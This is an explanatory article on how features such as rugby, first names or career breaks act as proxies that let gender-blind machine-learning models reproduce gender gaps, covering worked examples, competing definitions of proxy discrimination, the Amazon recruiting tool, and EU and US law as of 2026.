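# How proxy variables carry gender into AI models that are not given it, and how to detect and reduce this

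## How a model that is never given gender can still act on it

Employers, banks, universities and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a place or bail. Many of these models do not receive the person's gender, because the decision should not depend on it under the law or the organisation's own policy. Women and men can still get different results. A first name, a sport, a career break or a turn of phrase carries information about gender, and a model may learn to rely on that information even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call such a feature a proxy for gender.

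A company that wants a computer to sort job applications starts with training data, the records of past applicants. Each record contains features, which are the facts the model may use (a degree, years of experience, the words on the CV), and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the company hired the person. A learning algorithm, or learner, searches for the rule that gets from features to labels with the least error. That rule is the model, and its output for a new applicant is a prediction, or score. Somebody has to choose the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, points out that a "good employee" could be the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. One definition may put a group at a disadvantage where the other does not.

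Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. A gender-blind model does not receive gender as a feature. The hope that blindness will make a model fair is called "fairness through unawareness", and computer scientists have long doubted it. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) credits papers from 2008 and 2010 with showing that other variables can encode group membership.

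### Redundant encoding

The reason for the doubt is redundant encoding, which means that several other features contain the same information. If the gender column is deleted, the remaining columns together still hold much of its information. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list discrimination by this route among the practices that a fair system should prevent. They had online advertising in mind, where years of browsing may reveal a person's group even after someone has deleted the field that names it. They added that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anybody knowing it exists.

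How much gender information survives depends on the data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed the gender column from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and tried to predict it from what remained, including age, marital status and credit limit. Their best result was an AUC of 0.65, which means the classifier would score a random member of one gender above a random member of the other 65% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Free text can reveal far more, as a later example shows.

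A model gives weight to a feature when it helps predict the label, so information about gender does not create a gap on its own. But when the label differs by gender, a feature that correlates with gender will usually help, even if it has no bearing on the job. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, observe that some patterns in data are knowledge (smoking is associated with cancer) and others are stereotypes (girls like pink), and that learning algorithms have no general way to tell them apart. Some features, such as the age at which a person began to program, correlate with gender but also give some indication of how well that person programs.

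### The rugby example

An invented set of 1,000 job applicants, 500 men and 500 women, illustrates the mechanism. Past employers hired 60% of the men and 40% of the women regardless of skill, so the training labels contain a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women. Rugby appears on the CVs of 40% of the men and 4% of the women. The employers ignored it, hiring 60% of the men and 40% of the women whether or not they listed it.

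Now take gender away and let a model learn the hiring rate from rugby alone.

| | Men hired | Women hired | All hired | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rugby on CV | 120 of 200 | 8 of 20 | 128 of 220 | 58.2% |
| No rugby on CV | 180 of 300 | 192 of 480 | 372 of 780 | 47.7% |

The model scores a rugby player about ten and a half points above a non-player, although rugby made no difference to hiring within either gender. The gap arises entirely because 91% of players are men and employers preferred men. If employers had hired half of each gender, players and non-players would both have been hired at a rate of 50%, and the model would have given rugby no weight.

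The average score is 51.9% for men (0.40 × 58.2 + 0.60 × 47.7) and 48.1% for women (0.04 × 58.2 + 0.96 × 47.7). This one hobby restores 3.8 points of the original 20-point gap.

This model gives a man and a woman with the same CV the same score. The 20 women who play rugby do better than they would have done with the old employers, and the 300 men who do not play do worse. Women score lower on average because so few of them play rugby, which raises an applicant's score. The gap in average scores can understate the harm once somebody acts on them. If the company interviews every applicant who scores above 50%, it will interview the 200 men and 20 women who play rugby and no one else.

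A real CV contains more than one such clue. Suppose there are five, each as common among men and among women as rugby is, and each independent of the others within each gender, so that a man who plays rugby is no more likely than other men to show the remaining four. About 82% of the women then have none of the five, compared with 8% of the men. A model that learns the hiring rate for each combination predicts 41.7% for applicants with none, 52.1% for those with one and 59.2% for those with two. Its average prediction is 56.2% for men and 43.8% for women, which reproduces about 12.5 points of the 20-point gap. Real clues overlap, however, so membership of a rugby club would add little to a CV that already mentions rugby.

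In both cases, the gap in the scores equals the gap in the labels multiplied by how far the features separate the genders. To measure that separation, we estimate each applicant's probability of being a man from the features. We then subtract the women's average probability from the men's. With rugby alone, the averages are 59.4% for men and 40.6% for women. The difference is 0.189, so the score gap is 20 × 0.189, or 3.8 points. With five features, the difference is 0.624 and the score gap is 12.5 points. If the features revealed gender perfectly, the score gap would be the full 20 points.

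Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a rule of the same form for a slightly different quantity, the change in a model's score when researchers rewrite the same application to look like a man's or a woman's. Their proof assumes that the bias in the labels depends only on gender, as it does in the rugby example. They then tested the rule on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added bias by raising the men's scores and lowering the women's by the same average amount. Their models received no gender field, only some structured data and embeddings of the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text.

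A classifier could tell women from men using those embeddings with an AUC of 0.996, which is less surprising given that the texts still contained names and pronouns. Switching an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that its writer was a man by 0.91 on average. Under the rule, a two-point bias between men and women in the labels should therefore add about 1.8 points to the difference between the female and male versions, and the bias that Isley and colleagues measured rose roughly as expected.

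### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case outside the laboratory is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and had them recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

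By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and gave lower ratings to graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as writing in various programming languages. According to one of Dastin's sources, it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, including "executed" and "captured".

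The engineers made the programs neutral towards the particular terms they had found. This did not rule out other ways of sorting candidates that would have the same effect. As the rugby arithmetic suggests, neutralising a few terms out of 50,000 leaves many others that may be slightly more common on one gender's CVs. A word like "executed" is a much less obvious marker of gender than "women's". The tool also often recommended unqualified people and gave results that seemed almost random, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

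Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The names of the two colleges, the models themselves and the size of the penalty never became public. Dastin also did not report whether the models learned to predict hiring or something else. The case is good evidence that ordinary words on a CV can count against women, but it does not show by how much or exactly why.

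### Three sources of a gender gap

The cause of the gap in the rugby example is known because it is part of the setup. With real data, a difference between women's and men's scores may come from biased past decisions, real differences in the outcome, or unequal data quality, and often from a mixture of these.

A model can learn to discriminate from biased past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that in the 1980s a British medical school with too many applicants sorted them with the help of a computer program trained on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, much as the earlier selectors apparently had. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect in newer recruitment models, which researchers trained on scores with a deliberate gender bias. The models linked the scores to gender information in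 the applicants' texts and reproduced the bias.

Sometimes the label differs between women and men because the outcome did. In data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, women reoffended less often than men whether or not the tool had flagged them as risky. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) reports that 16% of flagged women reoffended, compared with 34% of flagged men, as did 7% of unflagged women and 11% of unflagged men. A model that is not given gender may then overstate women's risk, because it averages over women and men with similar records. Studies disagree on whether COMPAS does this. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites work that found COMPAS's scores equally accurate as probabilities for both genders, and other work that found the tool placed too many women in high-risk groups.

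A difference between men and women can be real without being natural or fair. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, a short interactive explanation, describes an imaginary college whose sexist culture lowered women's grades. The grades accurately record what happened, but a model that learns from them will keep predicting lower grades for women after the culture has improved. The recorded outcome is also not always the one the model is meant to predict. Risk tools commonly learn from arrests because nobody can observe crime directly, but arrests depend on the police as well as on the person arrested.

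Unequal data quality can mean that a feature measures the same thing less well for women. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a hiring process in which many suitable women had fewer years of experience than equally suitable men. A model given gender could correct for this, but one given only experience could not, and women's share of the people it selected fell from 27% to 17%.

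The training data may also contain too few women, though the evidence on this is less alarming than the usual warnings. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed women from training data or switched their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the resulting gender-blind models on unaltered data. Among people whose true label was favourable, they compared the shares of men and women whom the model correctly identified. On a dataset of incomes, the men's share was 8 percentage points higher before any changes. Removing 80% of the women raised the gap to 9 points, and removing all of them raised it to 21. Switching a fifth of the women's favourable labels also raised it to 21, and switching all of them raised it to 55. On chest X-rays, removing all the women raised the gap from 1 point to 6, while switching all of the women's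 favourable labels raised it to 48.

Gender was easy to infer in both datasets, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.998. In two others, where the protected attribute was ethnicity and the AUC stayed below 0.7, even switching every favourable label made no statistically significant difference. This fits the multiplication rule, which predicts that biased labels do most damage where the features reveal the group. The experiments provide little evidence about features that measure women badly, because Ceccon and colleagues varied the number of women and the labels, but not the quality of the measurements.

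Outside such experiments, the sources are hard to distinguish. Barocas and colleagues note that if one group of employees has lower performance ratings, the ratings alone cannot show whether the managers are prejudiced, the workplace is unwelcoming, the groups had different schooling or they differ in some other way. Most commentators blame past hiring decisions for the bias in Amazon's tool, but Isley and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the models lacked some job-relevant feature that correlates with gender, they could have used words such as "women's" as a substitute for it, even with unbiased labels. Something similar may have happened in their own data. Before they added any bias, their model scored the female version of an application about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 4 to 20, with a margin of error almost as large, and models with a broader set of features showed virtually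 no such difference.

### What "gender" and "sex" mean in the data

"Sex" commonly refers to a biological or legally registered category and "gender" to a social identity, but datasets seldom keep the two apart. The public COMPAS file has a column called "Sex Code". *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (2020) keeps that name, while *Equal Confusion Fairness* reports its results for the same tool by gender. The admissions study used the gender that applicants reported themselves. Most datasets allow only two values, as do the worked examples in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. A classifier that "infers gender" therefore predicts the value recorded in the dataset, whether the applicant or someone else entered it, and its accuracy doesn't show how well it works for people whom the available options didn't describe.

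## What makes a feature a proxy for gender

Researchers, lawyers and regulators use the word "proxy" to mean different things. Some call a feature a proxy for gender if it correlates with gender. Others also require the model to rely on the feature, or to rely on it because of the correlation. If any correlation is enough, a company that removes every proxy will have almost no features left. If only perfect stand-ins count, it will keep features such as playing rugby, which correlates with gender imperfectly. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) broke the existing definitions down into seven relationships between the possible proxy, the protected attribute (the "target") and the model's output.

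### Tschantz's seven relationships

All seven hold in the rugby example.

| Relationship | Meaning | In the rugby example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature allows someone to infer gender | 91% of players are men, against 38% of non-players |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the model's output | Players score 58.2%, non-players 47.7% |
| Target unused | The model does not use gender itself | The model has no gender column |
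| Bottom-line impact | The outputs differ by gender | Men average 51.9%, women 48.1% |
| Consequential use | Using the feature causes that difference | Without rugby, everyone scores 50% |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because gender is missing | With gender available, rugby adds nothing |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it reveals gender | If as many women as men played, rugby would get no weight |

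Tschantz calls the last three second-order because in each, one relationship causes another. A table of scores is not enough to identify them, so an auditor has to run an experiment. To find out whether the use of rugby causes the gap, the auditor can give every applicant the same value for rugby and run the trained model again. Here the gap disappears, which shows that the use of rugby causes it. In a larger model that also uses rugby, the gap might remain because it can come from another feature.

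To test for substitution, the auditor retrains the model with gender included. The model then learns hiring rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, and doesn't use rugby. To test for capacity-induced use, the auditor changes the data so that 110 men and 110 women play rugby. The old employers would have hired 66 of those men and 44 of those women. That is half the players, and they would also have hired half the non-players, so rugby no longer predicts who is hired.

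Substitution and capacity-induced use usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Some learning algorithms, such as ridge regression, spread weight over every feature that correlates with the label. Such an algorithm might use rugby because it reveals gender, and keep using it even when given gender as well. A company that is not allowed to use gender might buy an expensive test that predicts the label as well as gender does but has nothing to do with gender, so the test replaces gender without revealing it.

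Tschantz concludes that no subset of the seven elements is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of them hold, and as they hold more strongly. Capacity is the one element he would always require, but it is easy to satisfy, because an auditor who looks hard enough will find some in almost any feature. How much capacity a feature has also depends on which people the auditor counts and which other features the model uses. Rugby would have no capacity among applicants from a place where women played as often as men. The language people speak at home is a much better clue to whether they are immigrants if the model is also given the country they live in.

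"Use" is also ambiguous. An auditor can change one feature alone and see whether the output changes, or can ask what would happen if the feature changed in the world, along with everything it affects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that selects software engineers. The model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a great deal to years of programming experience, so editing the subject on the form barely changes the score. But students of software engineering start programming earlier than most, so an applicant who had chosen a different subject would have had different experience and a different score.

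### Three definitions that disagree

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require both capacity and use, but they set a demanding standard for capacity. The feature must predict gender, and gender must also predict the feature. They require both directions because, given enough features, a model's inputs taken together will predict almost any protected attribute, so a ban on one-way prediction would rule out most machine learning.

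Tschantz illustrates the two-way standard with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex does not reveal the number, so the number is not a proxy in this sense. The locker room is. A model that works out the room from the number therefore uses a proxy at an intermediate step, and Datta and colleagues search the model's code for steps of this kind. They score the association between a feature X and gender Z from 0 to 1:

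1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, or entropy, that remains about the feature once the person's gender is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. Rugby scores only about 0.10, because 60% of the men do not play. The measure of use is the chance that a decision would change if an applicant received the feature value of another applicant chosen at random. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 50%, that chance is 34% for rugby. The auditor chooses a threshold for each measure, and a person then judges whether any proxy use above the thresholds is acceptable.

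This definition does not require a gap in outcomes between groups. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that offers loans to people in mostly white postcodes and disguises this by also offering them to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Overall, the offers are not associated with race, but one step in the bank's program sorts applicants by race.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start instead from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows state which variables affect which others. For them a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that the modeller decides should not influence the prediction, such as a name. A model discriminates by proxy if setting the proxy to a different value would change the distribution of its predictions:

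P(R | do(P = p)) ≠ P(R | do(P = p′))

R is the prediction, P is the proxy, and "do" means somebody sets the value rather than observing it. The formula measures the proxy's total effect, so a model may use a name if doing so exactly cancels the name's influence through other features.

Kilbertus and colleagues also define the opposite of a proxy, a resolving variable, which gender affects in a way the modeller accepts. At Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a slightly higher one after adjustment for the departments they applied to. Someone who thinks the choice of department is up to the applicant will treat it as resolving, while someone who thinks the university steered women away from certain departments will not. The admissions figures cannot show which view is right.

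*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination by why a feature is useful. A neutral practice qualifies if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. In Tschantz's terms, this is capacity-induced use. Prince's slide presentation *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives an example involving gender, in which a car insurer's model uses shopping at a men's clothing store to predict claims.

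An example from Prince and Schwarcz shows that what a feature is a proxy for depends on why it predicts the outcome. A life insurer uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have these cancers in the family. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds. It is probably not doing so on grounds of race, even if Black customers pay more as a result, because membership would predict claims just as well among customers of the same race.

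The three definitions give different answers in a harmless case that Tschantz describes. A model predicts which exit a gym user would like to be picked up from, based on which locker room they used. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, this is proxy use of sex, because the room and the user's sex predict each other perfectly and the room affects the prediction. Only the human judgement at the end can excuse it. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, the room could be a proxy, because sex affects which room a person uses, but the modeller would have to label it as one and has no obvious reason to. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would not cover it, because the room is useful to the model for its location, not for its link to sex.

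Prince and Schwarcz suggest testing such cases by checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome in a model that controls for the protected attribute. This test fails in the gym example because everyone of the same sex uses the same room. The data therefore cannot show whether the room matters apart from sex, and finding out requires knowing the layout of the building.

Tschantz doubts that any precise definition could be used to ban proxies, because a narrow one would miss much of what worries people and a broad one would forbid almost all classification. This is a good objection to a single test, but an auditor can still measure each of the separate relationships and report the results.

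### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single feature, such as rugby. A complex proxy is a combination of features, each of which may look harmless. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later began to admit girls. Suppose it did so in 2000. Attendance reveals little about the gender of recent graduates, but an applicant in 2026 who attended the school and is over 45 is a man.

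In the extreme case, two features reveal gender perfectly together though neither carries any information about it alone. Suppose a company has two offices of equal size, each with as many women as men. Both record people's titles as 0 or 1, but 1 means "Mr" in one office and "Ms" in the other. The code reveals a person's gender only to someone who also knows the office, so screening features one at a time will miss the proxy. A model that can only add up weighted features cannot use the combination, but a decision tree can, which is why Weerts and colleagues recommend checking for proxy capacity with the same type of model that the company intends to use.

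An overall association score can understate how well some categories of a feature reveal gender. In the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, Weerts and colleagues measured the association between sex and a person's relationship to the householder at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. That looks modest, but 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were women. The other categories, such as "not in family", contained both sexes, which lowered the score.

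Location data may contain proxies that nobody would think to list. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell whether it is in the men's or the women's toilets. An algorithm that looks for people likely to click on an advert could pick up this difference without anyone having identified it.

### Proxies and legitimate predictors

A feature can differ between women and men and still be a legitimate predictor. Tschantz's clearest example concerns race. The genetic variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than others, but a doctor who tests for it to predict the disease is not using the test as a stand-in for race, because the variant is far more closely connected to the disease than race is.

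One useful test for a gender proxy is whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same gender. Playing rugby does not predict it, because the past employers ignored rugby.

Many real features are partly proxies and partly predictors. Suppose the employers in the example did value rugby, and hired 65% of the men who played and 45% of the women who played, 5 percentage points more than non-players of the same gender. Overall, they hired 139 of the 220 players, or 63.2%, and still 47.7% of non-players, so a gender-blind model scores players 15.5 points higher. A model that also receives gender scores them only 5 points higher than non-players of the same gender. The other 10.5 points arise because rugby stands in for gender in the first model. Economists call this omitted variable bias, and auditors have compared pairs of models this way to estimate how far a feature acts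 as a proxy.

When two features are almost interchangeable, some algorithms split the weight between them and others assign it more or less at random, so Tschantz warns that a fall in one feature's weight may mean little. The remaining 5 points are not necessarily legitimate, because the employers may have liked rugby players for reasons unrelated to the job.

Whether better data would help depends on why gender predicts the outcome in the first place. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three situations:

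- **Causal:** the attribute itself affects the outcome, as hormonal differences between the sexes affect life expectancy. No further data will make the attribute uninformative.
- **Opaque:** the attribute predicts something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on care. Devices that record sudden braking may change this.
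- **Indirect:** the attribute predicts something measurable that the model happens to lack. If a job requires height and the model has no data on height, it may use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer sex, because sex is a rough guide to height. Giving the model people's heights removes the reason to do so.

Real predictions often mix all three. A life insurer's model that infers sex from names would pick up the effects of hormones, smoking habits and social differences that nobody has recorded.

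### A strength test and a part-time job

Men do better than women on average in tests of strength, so a fire service's strength test has capacity for gender. If firefighters need strength to carry people out of buildings, the test will also predict performance within each gender, and Prince and Schwarcz's definition would not cover it. The test might even prevent proxy discrimination, because gender is less useful as a stand-in for strength when a model has a direct measure of it. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' approach, the modeller has to decide whether strength is a proxy or a resolving variable, and might reasonably treat it as resolving for a firefighter's job but as a proxy for an accountant's.

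A strength test is still unfair if it requires more strength than the job does, because it will exclude capable women for no benefit. A model trained on the ratings of fire chiefs who preferred men will give strength too much weight, for the same reason that the gender-blind model gave rugby 15.5 points when it was worth 5.

Part-time work can be a proxy for gender in one model and informative in its own right in another. Weerts and colleagues imagine a car insurer that lacks direct data on how carefully people drive. Its model may use part-time work because more women than men work part-time and women make fewer claims. This is proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, unless part-timers also make fewer claims because they drive to work less often. In hiring, ten years of half-time work usually means less experience than ten years of full-time work, so the feature can be informative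 for a reason that applies equally to both genders. An employer could test this by comparing the performance of men who worked part-time with that of men who did not. If the model's penalty for part-time work is much larger than the difference in performance, the model is probably picking up something else, such as earlier employers' reluctance to hire mothers.

### When proxy use is direct discrimination

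The law makes a different distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and in EU law an employer can hardly ever justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage, and an employer may defend such a rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Two cases from 1990 show why using a proxy may sometimes be direct discrimination, although most writers on algorithms have assumed it is indirect.

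In *Dekker*, a Dutch training centre refused to employ Elisabeth Dekker, its preferred candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse her pay during maternity leave. The Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because of pregnancy was direct sex discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council let people swim free once they had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this too was direct sex discrimination.

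Neither pregnancy nor pension status would stand out in an ordinary search for correlations. If 20 of the 500 women in the rugby example were pregnant and none of the men, pregnancy would score about 0.02 on the two-way measure of Datta and colleagues, well below rugby's 0.10. The score would be low because most women are not pregnant at any given time, even though pregnancy almost always identifies a woman. Pension status was also a weak indicator of sex in the population as a whole. Among people aged 60 to 64, however, it identified sex perfectly, so pension status and age together formed a complex proxy.

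Weerts and colleagues build on such cases to argue that some proxy use by algorithms is direct discrimination in EU law. Their argument has four premises:

1. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute. It does not require any intention to discriminate.
2. A decision based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to the attribute is a decision on grounds of that attribute, even if the criterion sounds neutral. *Dekker* is the model.
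3. A machine-learning model can contain such a criterion, as one feature or as a combination (proxy capacity).
4. If the criterion has a significant influence on the output and someone gets a worse result because of it, the model has treated that person less favourably on that ground (proxy use).

If the premises hold, a company generally cannot defend the model by showing that the feature predicts accurately. In 2011, the Court of Justice ruled against gender-based insurance premiums despite their accuracy.

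Most of the dispute is about how close an "inextricable" link must be. British courts require exact correspondence, which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, though not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. The Court of Justice has been less strict. In 2021 it found that a ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs at work could be direct discrimination because some religions require a large head covering, even though other people might wear a large sign for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues think the cases make most sense if the law requires a deterministic relationship, not just a strong correlation, though they acknowledge that no court has put it this way. Pregnancy is an example of such a relationship, because a woman can say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex.

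Taken alone, the "but for" reasoning would also count too many cases as discrimination. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. The employee argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakup and that her sex was only part of the background. Some philosophers object more fundamentally that one cannot imagine changing a person's sex or race while keeping everything else about them the same. Courts still make such comparisons routinely, so this objection weakens the theory more than it weakens a claimant's chances of winning.

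Nobody knows how complex a combination of features the courts will accept as a proxy, and a search through thousands of combinations will turn up some that match gender in the sample by chance. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their two tests as a way to find the clearest violations, and a model that passes them may still discriminate.

Marking down applicants who do not play rugby would almost certainly not count as direct discrimination, because the model disadvantages 300 men as well as 480 women. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better candidate, because it marked down graduates of two women's colleges, few of whom can have been men. The argument for direct discrimination is persuasive when a criterion affects almost only women, as this one did. Most of what a model learns from a CV is less closely tied to gender, like the verbs that male engineers tended to use, and a claimant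 would have to challenge it as indirect discrimination.

### The law in 2026

In the United States, that route has narrowed for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, and from 1977 its implementing regulation recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for the test. Neutral criteria now violate the rule only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute.

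The regulation still covers what Prince and Schwarcz call intentional proxy discrimination, but no longer covers the unintentional kind, which learning algorithms tend to produce. Lenders still may not use sex as a variable in a credit score. But if a lender's model learned to rely on something like rugby without anyone intending it, the regulation would not treat the resulting gap as discrimination. The rule is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps using it. Prince and Schwarcz would consider this potentially intentional, but the regulation refers to intention, not knowledge.

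Courts may reject the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, in employment and housing, but it has never ruled on such claims in credit. The CFPB relies on the wording of the Act, which lacks the references to effects that the Court found in the employment and housing statutes. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and calls the courts' likely view unclear. Lenders must also comply with state law, and according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep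 strict rules against discrimination.

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, by contrast define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis. Under this definition, only the strength of the correlation matters, and the regulations set no numerical threshold for it. A strength test for firefighters could therefore be a proxy for gender without being unlawful, because the regulations prohibit selection criteria that discriminate and leave employers their usual defences.

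European equality bodies have applied discrimination law to an algorithm without first identifying a proxy. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by gender in the way Facebook showed job adverts to Dutch users. The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. The complaints rested on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had placed job adverts without asking Facebook to target men or women. Facebook showed the adverts for stereotypically male jobs mostly to men and those for stereotypically female jobs mostly to women. In Tschantz's terms, this was evidence of bottom-line impact, but it did not show whether the system had relied on the gender in users' profiles, on proxies such as the pages they liked, or on both.

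## Which features reveal gender, and how strongly

Some features make a person's gender almost certain, while others barely change the odds. The Bayes factor measures this by how many times more common a feature is in one gender than in the other. In the rugby example, 40% of the men and 4% of the women play, so the factor is 10 in favor of men. If there are as many men as women, this means ten out of every eleven people who play are men. A factor of 1 means the feature gives no information about gender.

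| Feature | Place and period | Points to | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wife" in a census record | US, 1994 | Women | about 1,600 |
| Tackle football at school | US, 2025–26 | Men | about 250 |
| First name that software labels female | Trial authors, 87 countries | Women | about 50 |
| Childcare break of over six months | EU, 2018 | Women | about 25 |
| Shorter hours to care for family | Spain, 2025 | Women | about 10 |
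| School wrestling | US, 2024–25 | Men | 4 |
| School volleyball | US, 2024–25 | Women | over 4 |
| Wording of a work history | China, 2014–15 | Either | about 4 |
| School golf | US, 2025–26 | Men | 1.9 |
| Parental leave of any kind | Belgium, 2025 | Women | 1.6 |
| School soccer | US, 2024–25 | Men | 1.2 |

The factors for sports assume that schools have as many boys as girls, and the Belgian factor assumes that equal numbers of mothers and fathers could have taken leave.

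### Titles, family roles and first names

A title such as "Mr" or "Ms" directly indicates a person's gender, and some family roles do so almost as reliably. In the Adult census data, all but three of the people listed as wives were women. Since the dataset also has about two men for every woman, the label "wife" is about 1,600 times as common among women as among men.

On a CV, though, mentions of family can suggest a man rather than a woman. In Emory Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, the information systems researcher Prasanna Parasurama describes a study of applicants for technology jobs. The word "married" was more typical of men's CVs, and references to parenthood were among the strongest signs that an applicant was a man. Parasurama explains that employers tend to reward fathers and penalise mothers, so mothers avoid mentioning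 their children.

First names are the strongest clue to gender on most CVs. Researchers often use software to guess gender from names, and tests of this software show how strongly names indicate gender. In *Inferring gender from first names*, VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024) tested Genderize, a commercial tool, on the names of 32,968 cancer trial authors. It identified the gender of 96.6% of them correctly. Among those it could classify, it labelled 96.8% of the women and 1.9% of the men as female, so women were about 50 times as likely as men to be labelled female.

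That figure may make the tool look more accurate than it is, because the researchers had partly relied on typical names, such as John and Rebecca, to decide who was a man or a woman. Two other tests used self-reported gender. Seboe, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 runners from seven marathons and found error rates between 4.8% and 8.7%, counting unclassified names as errors. *What's in a Name?*, an article about a survey of 19,924 social scientists, gives an error rate of 4.6% for Genderize. The tools misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, and they misclassified all nonbinary people.

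Some names reveal gender much more strongly than others, which an average doesn't show. *Chapter 6 API*, part of an online guide for programmers, shows that Genderize rates Sasha as 51% likely to be male, Alex as 90% likely to be male and Alexandra as 98% likely to be female. If the underlying database has as many women as men, the factors are 1.04 for Sasha, 9 for Alex and 49 for Alexandra. So "Sasha" reveals almost nothing about gender, and "Alex" reveals about as much as rugby does in the invented example.

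Accuracy also varies by language. In the study of trial authors, it exceeded 98% for those working in Germany but stayed below 82% for those in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two tools disagreed on 13% of Persian names but only 3.5% of English ones. Spacing can matter too. Genderize made no prediction for two-part names written with a space, but got 76% of them right when VanHelene and colleagues removed the space.

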